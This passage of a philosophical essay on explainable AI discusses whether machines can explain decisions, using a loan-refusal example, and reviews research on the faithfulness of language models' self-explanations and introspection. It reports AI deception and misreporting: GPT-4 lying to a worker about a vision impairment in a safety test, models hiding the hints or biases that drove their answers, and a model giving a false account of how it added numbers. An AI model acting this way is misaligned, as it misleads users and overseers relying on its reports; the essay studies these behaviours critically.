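Schmidt is more doubtful that AI systems have alternatives. In *Let's Talk AI with Eva Schmidt* (Schmidt and Steffen 2025), Schmidt uses the philosopher Helen Steward's idea of two-way powers, which an agent can exercise or not exercise at a given moment. Someone standing at an open fridge can reach for the apple juice or decide not to. A fragile glass has only a one-way power, because it breaks whenever something hits it hard enough. Schmidt thinks current AI systems plausibly lack two-way powers. Since Schmidt also defends attributing practical reasons to AI systems, the two positions are consistent only if something can act for a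 reason without being able to refrain.

The agent also does better than the loan model on Graff's tests. It can receive evidence that a large debt doesn't matter in a particular case and change its recommendation in response. That doesn't prove that it takes the debt to count against a loan, but we would expect this disposition, among others, from something that did. Its concern with repayment comes from the lender's instructions, but bank employees also get many of their concerns from their employer, and we don't conclude that they have no reasons. The agent will also answer why-questions about itself in words, but Graff's condition requires those answers to be accurate, and the accuracy of a language model's account of itself has to be tested.

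One of Graff's arguments, which draws on Wittgenstein, is that AI systems don't have moral reasons because they don't share our "form of life". If this is right, the agent has no moral reasons however well it does on such tests. Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff* explains this in terms of a moral community whose members learn from each other and hold each other responsible, and to which AI systems don't fully belong. The argument has some force when a decision involves fairness or mercy, but less against a narrower claim, such as that the agent asked for the contract in order to check the debt, because that reason doesn't have to be a moral one.

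The two kinds of system can also work together. Suppose the agent sends an applicant's figures to the loan model, gets back a score of 0.1 and refuses the loan. If the agent has reasons at all, the low score was its reason for refusing. The explanation of the score consists of the formulas, the two inputs and the loan records the formulas came from. A human officer who relied on the score would also have the low score as a reason for refusing, and might be just as unable to say why a high total should count against anyone.

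## Can a machine perform the act of explaining?

An explanation can be a text, like the lender's letter about debt and income, or an act, as when a doctor explains how a vaccine works. If it is an act, a letter that contains only true sentences might still leave the refusal unexplained, if nobody used those sentences to explain it. Perhaps the program that wrote the letter explained the refusal, perhaps the lender did so by running the program, or perhaps nobody did.

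### What people do when they explain

The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished three kinds of act that people perform in speaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* illustrates them with a woman who tells a skater that the ice is thin. Uttering a sentence with that meaning is a locutionary act. In uttering it she also warns the skater, which is an illocutionary act that she has performed whatever the skater does next. If by warning the skater she persuades them to turn back, or tempts them to take a risk, that is a perlocutionary act.

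Explaining seems to belong with warning, since a teacher can explain fractions to a class that still doesn't understand them afterwards. But explaining takes more than saying the right words. Someone who says "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" while asleep hasn't promised anything, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* points out. Gaszczyk, in *Helping others to understand*, describes a teacher who reads a textbook aloud without understanding it. The pupils may learn the subject, but the teacher has no intention to explain and so arguably performs only a locutionary act.

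Peter Achinstein made this intention central to a theory of explaining in 1983. As Gaszczyk and *From Philosophy to Interfaces* (2021) present the theory, someone who explains a thing must meet roughly these conditions:

- They understand it themselves.
- They give a correct and informative answer to a question about it.
- They intend the answer to make it understandable to the audience, by giving the audience the relevant knowledge.

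According to *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2021), intention separates explaining from merely answering. A clerk who reads "debt too high" off a screen to get rid of a caller has answered the question but hasn't explained anything.

*From Philosophy to Interfaces* infers that filling in the blanks of a prepared answer isn't explaining either. This would rule out MYCIN, which used templates to put its rules into English, and probably the lender's letter too. The inference seems too quick, because a pharmacist who writes a dose into a standard leaflet may still want the patient to understand it. Templates make it easy to answer without that intention, but they don't prevent anyone from having it.

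Gaszczyk's own account concerns what makes an explanation proper. It follows the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who compared speech acts to games. On this view, a rule defines each act, but people can break the rule and still perform the act, so a false assertion is faulty but still an assertion. For explaining, Gaszczyk proposes the rule that one must explain a phenomenon only in a way that puts the audience in a position to understand it.

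On this account, explainers need not believe what they say. Stella, a creationist, teaches a university course on evolution because she thinks teachers should present the best science. Her students come to understand evolution, although she thinks the theory is false. The explanation need not be entirely true either. Bill tells a primary school class that humans descended from apes. He knows that humans and great apes share an ancestor, but the simpler version gives the children a partial understanding they can improve on later. Achinstein's theory excludes Bill's explanation because it would produce false beliefs.

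If Stella can explain evolution without believing in it, a program's lack of beliefs about loans doesn't prove that it can't explain why a loan was refused. But Stella knows the theory very well, and she speaks in order to teach it.

### The argument that machines can't explain

Someone who accepts Achinstein's conditions can argue as follows:

1. Explaining is an illocutionary act.
2. Performing it requires an intention to make something understandable to somebody.
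3. Machines have no such intentions.
4. So machines don't explain.

O'Hara (2020), in *Explainable AI and the philosophy and practice of explanation*, similarly concludes that no program can compute the act of explaining, because it is an illocutionary act, and a process rather than a text. In O'Hara's view, computed accounts of a system's output are only material for people to explain with. The point about processes doesn't establish much, since a conversation is also a process and a program can carry one on, so the argument has to rest on what an illocutionary act requires.

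The third premise is clearly true of a program that only fills in a letter, but much less clearly true of language models. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn deny that such models can form intentions. Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, leaves that question open and argues only that they can't form intentions about anyone's mental states. This would be enough to rule out assertion, because Tiehen starts from an account on which a speaker who asserts something intends the listener to form a belief, partly by recognising that intention.

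Tiehen's argument begins with causation. Church records from Murcia in Spain from 1600 to 1836 show that rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. The economists who studied the records think that droughts led people to pray and also tended to end in rain, but the correlation is also consistent with prayer bringing rain. Judea Pearl concludes from such cases that no system can learn what causes what from statistics alone, and Tiehen applies this to language models. People understand beliefs and desires through their causes and effects, so a model that can't grasp causation can't grasp beliefs, and can't intend to change one. Tiehen says that if the church used a chatbot to answer prayer requests, it would be only a "prayer parrot", even if it wrote "Please God, make it rain" on all the right occasions.

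It is doubtful that Pearl's point extends to language models. Their training text includes reports of experiments and many statements about what causes what, as well as records of which events occurred together. Developers also train models by letting them act, for instance by having them change a piece of code and run it to see whether the change worked. This is the kind of intervention that Pearl says causal learning needs.

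Tiehen also has to account for test results such as those Winnie Street and colleagues reported in 2024. GPT-4 correctly answered 93% of questions about sixfold nested mental states ("I know that you believe that I want ..."), compared with 82% for people. Tiehen replies that a model can do this by learning how words like "believe" occur together, without any theory of what beliefs do. A test score can't rule this out, but behaviour outside such tests may be better evidence. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes an early safety test in which a freelance worker jokingly asked GPT-4 whether it was a robot. The model wrote in its private reasoning that it should make up an excuse, then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The paper treats this as an anecdote that may still count against the claim that language models can't form communicative intentions.

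The second premise seems weaker still, because philosophers dispute it even for human speakers. In *Speech Acts*, Harris, Fogal and Moss sort theories of illocutionary acts into five families, based on convention, the speaker's intention, the utterance's function, the mental state it expresses, or the norms that govern it. Only one family makes the intention essential. Tiehen admits to assuming without argument that speakers must be able to represent mental states. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel require only that a speaker have an objective, which is easier to attribute to a machine. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) suggest a middle category of "proto-assertion", which resembles assertion but demands less.

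*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses an airport announcement of a gate change that sometimes comes from an employee and sometimes from a computer. Travellers learn of the change equally well either way. We could say that only the employee makes an assertion and call the computer's announcement a "quasi-assertion", but the new word wouldn't show that travellers learn from it in a different way. Likewise, calling a computer's explanation of a refused loan a "quasi-explanation" wouldn't show that the applicant learns from it in a different way.

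### Does the lender explain by means of the machine?

A defender of all three premises can still say that somebody explained the refusal. A developer at the lender wrote the sentence "Your debt of ... is too high for your income of ..." so that applicants would understand their refusals. Textbook writers explain things to readers they will never meet, and the developer seems to have done the same, with the program merely delivering the explanation.

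This works well for a template, because the developer knew what every letter would contain, but less well if a language model writes the letters and answers questions about them. Suppose the applicant with an income of 0.6 asks whether cutting their debt to 0.366 would be enough. The language model runs the loan model, gets a score of 0.468, and replies that it wouldn't, but that a debt of 0.35 would. Nobody at the lender anticipated the question or knows the answer. The lender's general intention that applicants understand their refusals may not be enough for it to count as having explained this one. Gaszczyk considers someone who, when a friend asks about evolution, tells the friend to watch a TED talk. That person hasn't explained evolution, only told the friend where to find an explanation. A lender that directs its applicants to a chatbot is in a similar position.

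The reply looks better if explaining requires a commitment rather than an intention. *Making AI Intelligible* traces to the philosopher Charles Peirce several theories on which asserting something means committing oneself to it. People can then ask the speaker for evidence and complain if the statement is false. A chatbot can hardly bear the consequences of a false letter, but a lender can promise in advance to stand by whatever its chatbot writes.

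*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that treating chatbots as someone's proxies doesn't solve the problem, because the commitments made by asserting or promising something hold between a particular speaker and a particular addressee. The paper finds that responsibility then seems to belong to the chatbot itself, which creates a dilemma, because one way to avoid that conclusion is to deny that chatbots speak at all. For the loan letter, the practical part of the problem seems manageable, since the lender's promise settles who has to put things right if the letter is wrong. But the promise doesn't settle who explained the refusal, because one party can be responsible for putting right what another did.

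### Defining explaining by its function

Another reply drops the second premise. In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) treat an explanation as an act of conveying information to an audience so that they gain some relevant understanding. Following the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, they define explanation by its function, which is to produce the right kind of understanding in the right circumstances. The explainer can be a person or a fully automated generator of explanations. People can also use explanations to mislead, but Nyrup and Robinson regard this as parasitic on the normal use, as lying is on honest assertion.

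By this standard, the exchange about a debt of 0.366 is an explanation if it enables the applicant to work out what to do. We don't first have to establish whether the language model intended anything. The drawback is that the teacher who reads a textbook aloud without understanding it may also have explained the subject, as long as the pupils can follow.

A function can also come from history. Ruth Millikan holds that ordinary statements have the function of causing beliefs because they caused beliefs in the past and people kept using them for that reason. Suppose a lender tries two refusal letters. Applicants understand their refusals better with letter A but complain less with letter B, so the lender keeps B. On a view like Millikan's, B has the function of preventing complaints, even if some applicants learn something from it. A chatbot trained on users' ratings raises the same doubt,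 because training may have favoured its answers for pleasing people rather than for helping them understand. So a functional definition allows machines to explain, but whether a given machine does may depend on a history that its users can't see.

### Communication without shared thoughts

Esposito draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's theory of communication, in which each participant forms their own thoughts in response to what the other contributes, and neither has access to the other's mind. This lack of access is normal in communication, not a defect. Esposito therefore rejects the view that a speaker passes all or part of a thought to the listener. When a listener is puzzled, the speaker reformulates, adding something that makes it easier to continue. An explanation is a reformulation of this kind, and it succeeds when the listener understands enough to respond, object or elaborate.

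Esposito infers that a machine can take part in an explanation without revealing its workings or having a mind like ours. The applicant who asks about a debt of 0.366 and gets a usable reply has received a suitable reformulation.

This answers anyone who thinks that explaining requires a meeting of minds. It is less effective against Achinstein, who requires only that the speaker have an intention, which can be as private as Luhmann's theory requires. Esposito even describes listeners as starting from what their partners provide "and their intention to communicate". A machine may qualify if the listener only has to assume such an intention, but if the speaker must actually have one, we still need to know whether a machine can.

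The test of success also seems too easy to pass. McDonnell's rejected applicant could respond, object and elaborate at length about the short employment contract without learning of the ethnic bias behind the rejection. Communication would continue smoothly, so the explanation would pass. Anyone who applies Esposito's account to loan decisions must therefore separately require that the reformulation be true of the program in the respects that matter to the applicant.

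### Explaining as something two people do together

The accounts so far mostly describe a speaker who gives an explanation and an audience that receives it. A group of linguists, psychologists, sociologists and computer scientists instead treat explaining as a social practice, in which explainer and explainee build understanding together. They criticise XAI research for treating the explainee as passive. Adapting an explanation beforehand to somebody's profession or personality doesn't solve this, because their understanding changes during the conversation.

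Monitoring and scaffolding are central to their view. Monitoring means using the explainee's questions, hesitations or puzzled looks to keep track of how well they are following. Scaffolding means giving them as much help as they need at that point, such as a simpler example or a hint, and reducing it as they begin to manage alone. The explainee contributes by giving the signals that guide the explainer.

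What needs explaining (the explanandum) can change too. In the group's example, an algorithm recommends a very unusual combination of further training to a job seeker. The job seeker may first want the reasons for the recommendation and then, once these are clear, advice on whether to accept it. The explanandum is a "moving target" that the two people settle as they talk.

Similarly, the loan applicant might ask why the lender refused, then why debt counts for so much, and finally whether a raise would help. Unlike a fixed letter, a chatbot can check for confusion by asking what the applicant took the letter to mean, correct a mistaken idea about a minimum income, and stop giving examples once the applicant predicts a few decisions correctly. It may do this better than a hurried loan officer.

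But the view describes both partners as social agents with goals and intentions, so it doesn't settle whether a chatbot can be a partner in the full sense. Letting the explanandum change during the conversation also carries a practical risk. A lender would usually rather discuss how an applicant could qualify next year than whether this year's refusal was fair. If its chatbot keeps turning the conversation towards saving plans, the applicant may leave with a good understanding of how to qualify when they had come to ask whether the refusal was fair.

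### Is there an explanation before anyone asks?

Robert Nozick described explanation as a relation between truths that holds whether or not anyone knows about it. On his account, nothing explains itself, no two things explain each other, and if X explains Y and Y explains Z, then X explains Z. If he is right, a machine could at best report explanations that already exist.

Tarek Besold and Sara Uckelman argue in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* that this is nearly useless for explanations of automated decisions. They object that Nozick gives no argument for these properties, and offer counterexamples. The Axiom of Choice and Zorn's Lemma, two equivalent principles of mathematics, can each explain the other, depending on which a student learned first. In a long chain where each step explains the next, the first may be too remote to explain the last.

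Besold and Uckelman's most persuasive example is the question of why a car is red. One could answer that it reflects light of a certain wavelength, that somebody painted it red, that nobody painted it blue, that its owner loves red, or that the dealer had no other colours. All five answers could be true, but the first suits a physics lesson, while the third suits a workshop that was supposed to repaint the car. Besold and Uckelman conclude that a reason is an explanation in a given context only if it is relevant to the purpose of the question and lets the hearer act in a more informed way. It must also be at least approximately true. "The algorithm output a no" is a reason for a refused loan, but, like telling a child "because I said so", it gives the applicant little help.

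A defender of Nozick could reply that all five relations hold and the context only selects which one to mention. Besold and Uckelman partly allow for this reply, since they don't think one has to give up Nozick's relation entirely. The compromise works well for the loan model. The program would approve a debt of 0.35 whether or not anybody asks, but only a question makes that fact more useful to the applicant than the thousands of other facts about the program.

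Nyrup and Robinson define explainability relative to a context, in a framework they call explanatory pragmatism. Something is explainable by an explainer S to an audience A, in a conversational context C, to the extent that S can convey information that enables A to draw the inferences needed for the purposes that matter in C. The purposes are those of the people discussing whether the system is explainable, who may not include the audience. A regulator can therefore insist that applicants should be able to contest refusals, even if most applicants only want to know when to reapply.

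Even simple information can fail to support the inferences people need. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a system that predicts traffic jams at a junction whenever certain pixels in its camera images show activity. If the pixels are scattered over several cameras, nobody can connect the rule to anything they know about traffic. If the pixels show a turn-off onto a road that leads to the junction, the rule makes sense, and people can foresee that roadworks might disrupt it. If they show a car park across town, people know what the pixels represent but not why it matters. The quantity h2 in the loan model resembles the scattered pixels, so the model is explainable to an analyst who needs to reproduce scores, but much less so to one who needs to judge whether h2 will still be reliable after a recession.

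Nyrup and Robinson apply the framework to a model that a Beijing hospital used to predict whether patients with brain injuries would regain consciousness. When its developers tested it on cases outside the training data, it was right 88% of the time. Because the model adds up only nine weighted inputs and neuroscientists are familiar with the brain areas involved, Nyrup and Robinson consider it highly explainable to researchers who want to compare it with earlier studies. It is not necessarily as explainable to a physician deciding about life support.

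The obvious worry is that anything could then count as a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson discuss relatives who ask why an AI system predicts that a patient won't wake up. If the relatives believe in astrology, and the only purpose is to let them tell a coherent story about the illness, the position of the stars explains the prediction well. Nyrup and Robinson accept this but point out that truth is nearly always one of the purposes too. If someone leaves it out, critics can attack the choice of purpose as paternalistic or manipulative. Nyrup and Robinson compare "good explanation" to "tall". Someone who is 180 cm may be tall for a miner and short for a basketball player, but in each case there is a fact about whether they are tall.

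This defence is reasonable, but it depends heavily on who sets the purpose. If a lender's only aim is that applicants accept refusals calmly, a soothing letter with an invented reason might count as a good explanation by the lender's standard. A critic could use the framework to identify what is wrong with that aim, but the framework alone wouldn't rule out the letter.

### Is the explanation waiting inside the model?

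Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026), in *Emergent, not Immanent*, go further than the pragmatists. They draw on the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad, who denies that observers and the things they observe exist separately before an observation. Applied to XAI, this means that an explanation emerges from the model, the person, the tool and the situation together, rather than already existing inside the model.

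They compare three attitudes to XAI tools, using metaphors from optics. Under refraction, the tool is a lens that shows what is in the model. Morreale and colleagues find this attitude in saliency maps. Under reflection, the tool is a mirror that gives a distorted picture of something that is still there beforehand. SHAP and LIME fit this description. Under diffraction, the tool helps to produce what people see, as the set-up of some experiments in quantum physics determines whether light shows a wave pattern. They write this as

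δ = D(M, A, H, C)

where M is the model, A the tool, H the human and C the context. An explanation comes from a person's interpretation of several such results combined, and the person changes in the process. The formula is a summary of the idea and can't be used to calculate anything.

Researchers studying circuits in a language model grouped several features under the label "Michael Jordan", but some of these features responded more strongly to Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson or air conditioners. Morreale and colleagues take this as a sign that the researchers put a human concept into the model instead of finding one there.

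The example shows that a label can be wrong, but only because there is a fact about what the features respond to. The loan model supports part of the Baradian view. Income's share of the score changed sign with the baseline, so nobody could have found a single correct share for income by examining the program more closely. Once someone has chosen a baseline, though, everyone who does the calculation correctly gets the same result, and the program refuses this applicant at a debt of 0.366 whatever tool or theory they use to study it.

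If explaining is an act, it would be odd to look for it inside a model, just as it would be odd to look for a warning inside thin ice. One can accept this without accepting Barad's metaphysics. The ice is thin before anyone mentions it, and a person who warns of thin ice where it is thick is mistaken. A person or machine that explains a loan refusal by citing a minimum income the model doesn't have is also mistaken.

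## When a language model says why it answered, has it explained itself?

Suppose the lender replaces the loan formula with a language model that reads the applications. The model refuses the applicant with an income of 0.6 and a debt of 0.5. When the applicant asks why, the model writes that their debt was too high for their income. Researchers call this a self-explanation, which *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines as an explanation that a language model produces about its own outputs.

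The sentence is plausible if it sounds like a good reason to refuse a loan. It is faithful if it matches what the model computed, so that the debt and the income did lead to the refusal. The model is bound by it if, having given this reason, it must either refuse other applicants in the same position or withdraw the reason.

Language models are very good at giving plausible explanations because they have learned from huge amounts of text in which people give reasons. Plausibility is therefore poor evidence of faithfulness. A model that refused the applicant because of their surname could have written the same sentence about debt.

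### Do models mention what changed their answers?

Nobody can simply read a large model's reasons off its parameters, so researchers often test faithfulness by planting a cause and checking whether the model mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer always came first, followed by a new question. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the first option for the new question too. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), the models' step-by-step reasoning never mentioned the order of the options as a factor.

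Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out long working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This could be more faithful than an explanation written afterwards, because the model reads its working as it continues and can use it to reach the answer. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted six kinds of hints in exam questions to test whether reasoning models would acknowledge using them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of the cases where a hint had influenced its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

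In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the answer as influenced and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the chain of thought depended on the hint. The five hints that added text to the question influenced 10,276 answers. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, but the rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

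Young also counted acknowledgements a second way, accepting any keyword match and asking a panel of three AI judges about the cases without one.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the keyword count |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
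| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody got this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The result for the professor hint depends heavily on how faithfulness is defined. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but Claude judged that they openly relied on the professor's opinion only about half the time. Similarly, a loan officer who writes "I noted the applicant's nationality, but decided on the debt" mentions nationality while denying that it affected the decision.

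Some answers may leave the hint unmentioned because it had no influence. A model sometimes changes its answer by chance, and the new answer may happen to be the hinted one. The sixth hint, which moved the target answer to the first position, influenced only 186 of about 6,000 answers. If chance produced that many of the 650 switches attributed to the earlier-conversation hint, the acknowledgement rate for the rest would be about 50% instead of 35.5%, and about half of the influenced answers would still not mention the hint.

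The rates don't seem to be fixed properties of the models either. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, nearly twice its earlier result. Young thinks more explicit hints, a broader standard for acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the difference.

The final answer may matter more to the refused applicant than the chain of thought, because the answer is what a lender would normally pass on. A rough keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, which is a bit strong, because the models were asked to select an answer, not to say what had influenced them. But anyone who took the final answer as a full account would not have learned about the hint.

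Planted hints are also unusually easy to notice. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for biases that models already had, in loan applications and other tasks. It found that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and QwQ-32B each had three biases that affected loan decisions but hardly ever appeared in the stated reasoning. Both models favoured minority applicants. QwQ-32B also had an unstated gender bias, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had one based on writing style. QwQ-32B is a reasoning model, so the extra training had changed which biases went unmentioned but not how many. The paper suggests that such biases may be harder to put into words than a hint that appears in the question.

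A more recent model did no better on one task. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8's values biased its answers in a task called Donation Bet, though in its full chain of thought the model almost always denied any bias. Summaries of the same kind of reasoning sometimes seemed more candid than the reasoning itself. A summary might say that an estimate was "still below the 31M threshold" and so needed rethinking, a connection that the original reasoning probably didn't make as explicitly.

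### How a model added 36 and 59

A planted hint reveals that an explanation left something out, but not what the model did instead. For that, researchers have to look inside. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. They found two routes that run in parallel:

1. On the rough route, the model treats the problem as a number near 36 plus a number near 60, and concludes that the sum is near 92.
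2. On the exact route, it looks only at the last digits. It has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
3. The routes then combine. Of all the numbers ending in 5, the closest to 92 is 95, and the model answers 95.

The researchers asked the model how it had got this answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. That is the method children learn at school. When the researchers traced how the model reached 95 in this conversation, they found the same two routes as before.

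The reply is partly right, since the model did use the last digits of both numbers. But no step in the traced routes carries a 1, and the reply leaves out the rough estimate.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to add and learning to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, so when asked how it got 95, it gave the kind of explanation people write. It learned to add because training rewarded correct predictions, which did not require it to add the way people say they do.

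The routes are somewhat uncertain, because the researchers traced them in a more readable stand-in that reproduces the model imperfectly. They say the technique gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so a step may exist even if nobody found it. The evidence for the last-digit route is better, because the researchers also intervened in the model itself. The same "6 plus 9" component was active when the model filled in the year of volume 36 of a journal that began around 1960, which meant adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced it with the component for "9 plus 9", the model wrote 1998 instead of 1995.

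The model's reply, "carry the 1", is false as an account of how it added 36 and 59, but one could defend it using Müller's distinction between a justification and a list of causes. It is an excellent answer to a child who wants to know why the sum is 95, because it shows that 95 is correct. The difference could matter to somebody checking the model for mistakes. A person who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, while a model whose rough estimate put the sum near 102 would get 105, and nobody who believed the model's reply would be looking for that error.

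Some explanations are more accurate than this. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a problem that required the square root of 0.64, where the model's written steps matched an internal step that computed the square root of 64. When the model needed the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily calculate, it wrote that it had run a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to that answer. The written steps might look equally good in all three cases.

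### Do stated reasons predict what the model will do?

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests give too gloomy a picture because they are built to find failures and don't count what explanations get right. Their premise is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will behave in similar cases.

In their experiment, a model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts what the first will say about a patient who differs in one or two respects, once without seeing the explanation and once after reading it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

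(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the second model is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 84% of the time with it, the explanation has removed 4 of the 20 percentage points of error, so it scores 20%.

The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 37%. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

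But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the next case wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on. Its explanation was that the numbers were equal and it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve.

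The results mostly don't support the idea that models hide their social biases in particular. When models guessed people's incomes, their explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to mislead if the two people differed in education, while a difference in sex, race or age had no effect. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts.

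This is good evidence that self-explanations contain information about what a model will do, but weaker evidence that they describe how the model does it. The two versions of the loan formula, one with h1 and h2 and the other with k1 and k2, refuse exactly the same people, so an explanation taken from either would perfectly predict the other's decisions. Prediction may be enough for an applicant who wants to know when to reapply, but an engineer who wants to repair the model also needs to know how it works.

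They also found that a model's own explanations were more useful than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some access to itself that outsiders lack, though this access may be fairly undemanding. A model that works through the case again will tend to give weight to the same considerations as it did the first time, and it can report those without examining what it did before.

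### Can a model detect its own internal states?

Researchers have also tested this access directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for counting a model's report about itself as introspection:

- The report is accurate.
- It depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report.
- The influence is internal. The model doesn't work out its state by reading what it has already written.
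- The model represents the state to itself before putting it into words.

The last condition excludes reports that are true for the wrong reason. Suppose researchers stimulate the parts of a model that make it output "love", then ask what it is thinking about. The model begins with the usual words, "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes the next word "love". The report is true, but the model may not have detected anything about its own internal state.

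Lindsey therefore asked Claude models whether they detected an injected thought. To inject one, he recorded a model's activations when someone asked about a word such as "dust", subtracted its average activations for other words, and added the difference to its activations during the test. At the best strength and layer, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the right concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections also didn't make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions.

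The model failed much more often than it succeeded. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. Even the successful reports contained details that nobody could check, such as claims about how the thought felt, and Lindsey warns that the model may have invented these.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) suspect that models detect only that something is odd. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had detected injections well in the original kind of test, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models still couldn't reliably tell the two apart. Singh and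 colleagues point out that a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity got too large would be reliable without monitoring itself in any interesting sense.

Their criticism applies better to detecting an injection than to naming the injected concept, since a model couldn't identify the concept as dust from a general sense of oddness alone. However, injecting a concept also makes the model more likely to say its name, as in the example about love, so naming the concept isn't decisive evidence either. Singh and colleagues used open-weight models because outsiders can't alter the activations of Anthropic's models. They don't conclude that models are incapable of introspection.

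Results from 2026 point in different directions:

- Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters detected only 0.3% of injections at first. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it detected 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.
- Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked eight open-weight models whether somebody had altered their computation. None did better than chance, although the information needed for a correct answer was present inside them. One model always gave the same answer, but its confidence in that answer varied slightly with whether there had been an alteration.
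- *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) looked at how models process injected states. It concludes that a model handles information about its own state, and regulates whether to report it, before it answers.
- *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an injected pain state that changed a model's behaviour and that researchers could read from its activations. The model almost never reported it more often than in control trials, though researchers could train it to name the state without error.

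These findings can be reconciled, because a model can contain information about its own state without reporting it when asked, and the prompt or further training can change whether it does. A model's denial that anything influenced it is therefore very weak evidence that nothing did, since the model may have failed to report an influence that was there.

Even perfect detection of injected concepts wouldn't show that a model knows why it refused a loan. To know that, it would have to identify which of its states made the difference. Plunkett and colleagues came closer to showing that models can do this in 2025. According to Singh and colleagues, Plunkett's team trained models to weigh the features of a case by randomly chosen amounts and found that the models could report those weights accurately. A lender's model that had learned to weigh debt three times as heavily as income might be able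 to tell the applicant that. Plunkett and colleagues accept that such reports may come from stored knowledge rather than from observing the decision as it is made. A person can likewise know that they are strict about punctuality without having observed themselves being strict this morning. Such a report would be good enough for the applicant, provided the model applied its usual weights in their case.

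### Are people any better?

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't report what caused their own behaviour. In their best-known experiment, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but people strongly preferred the one furthest to the right. None of them gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that position could have played a part when the researchers asked.

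This is much like the 2023 experiment in which models preferred the first option and never mentioned its position. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people asked for reasons often apply common ideas about what makes someone like a pair of stockings, such as the knit or the feel, instead of looking inward. Their evidence was that observers with no access to the participants' thoughts tended to name the same causes as the participants. Lindsey and colleagues give a similar explanation for the addition case.

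The shoppers' wrong explanations don't make a model's explanation more accurate, even if critics do hold machines to a double standard. If a loan officer says that an applicant's nationality played no part in a decision, a careful auditor compares how the officer treated applicants of different nationalities. The human evidence is a good reason to check models in the same way, and perhaps to trust loan officers' explanations a little less.

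The comparison also has limits. Nisbett and Wilson didn't show that people are always wrong about themselves. Someone who took out a loan to pay for a wedding can usually tell you so, and a stranger couldn't guess it. Peters stresses that people also tend to act on the reasons they have given. The model has one practical advantage, because researchers can run it again on the same application with a single detail changed, whereas a shopper sent back to the table would remember the first visit.

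### Is the model bound by what it said?

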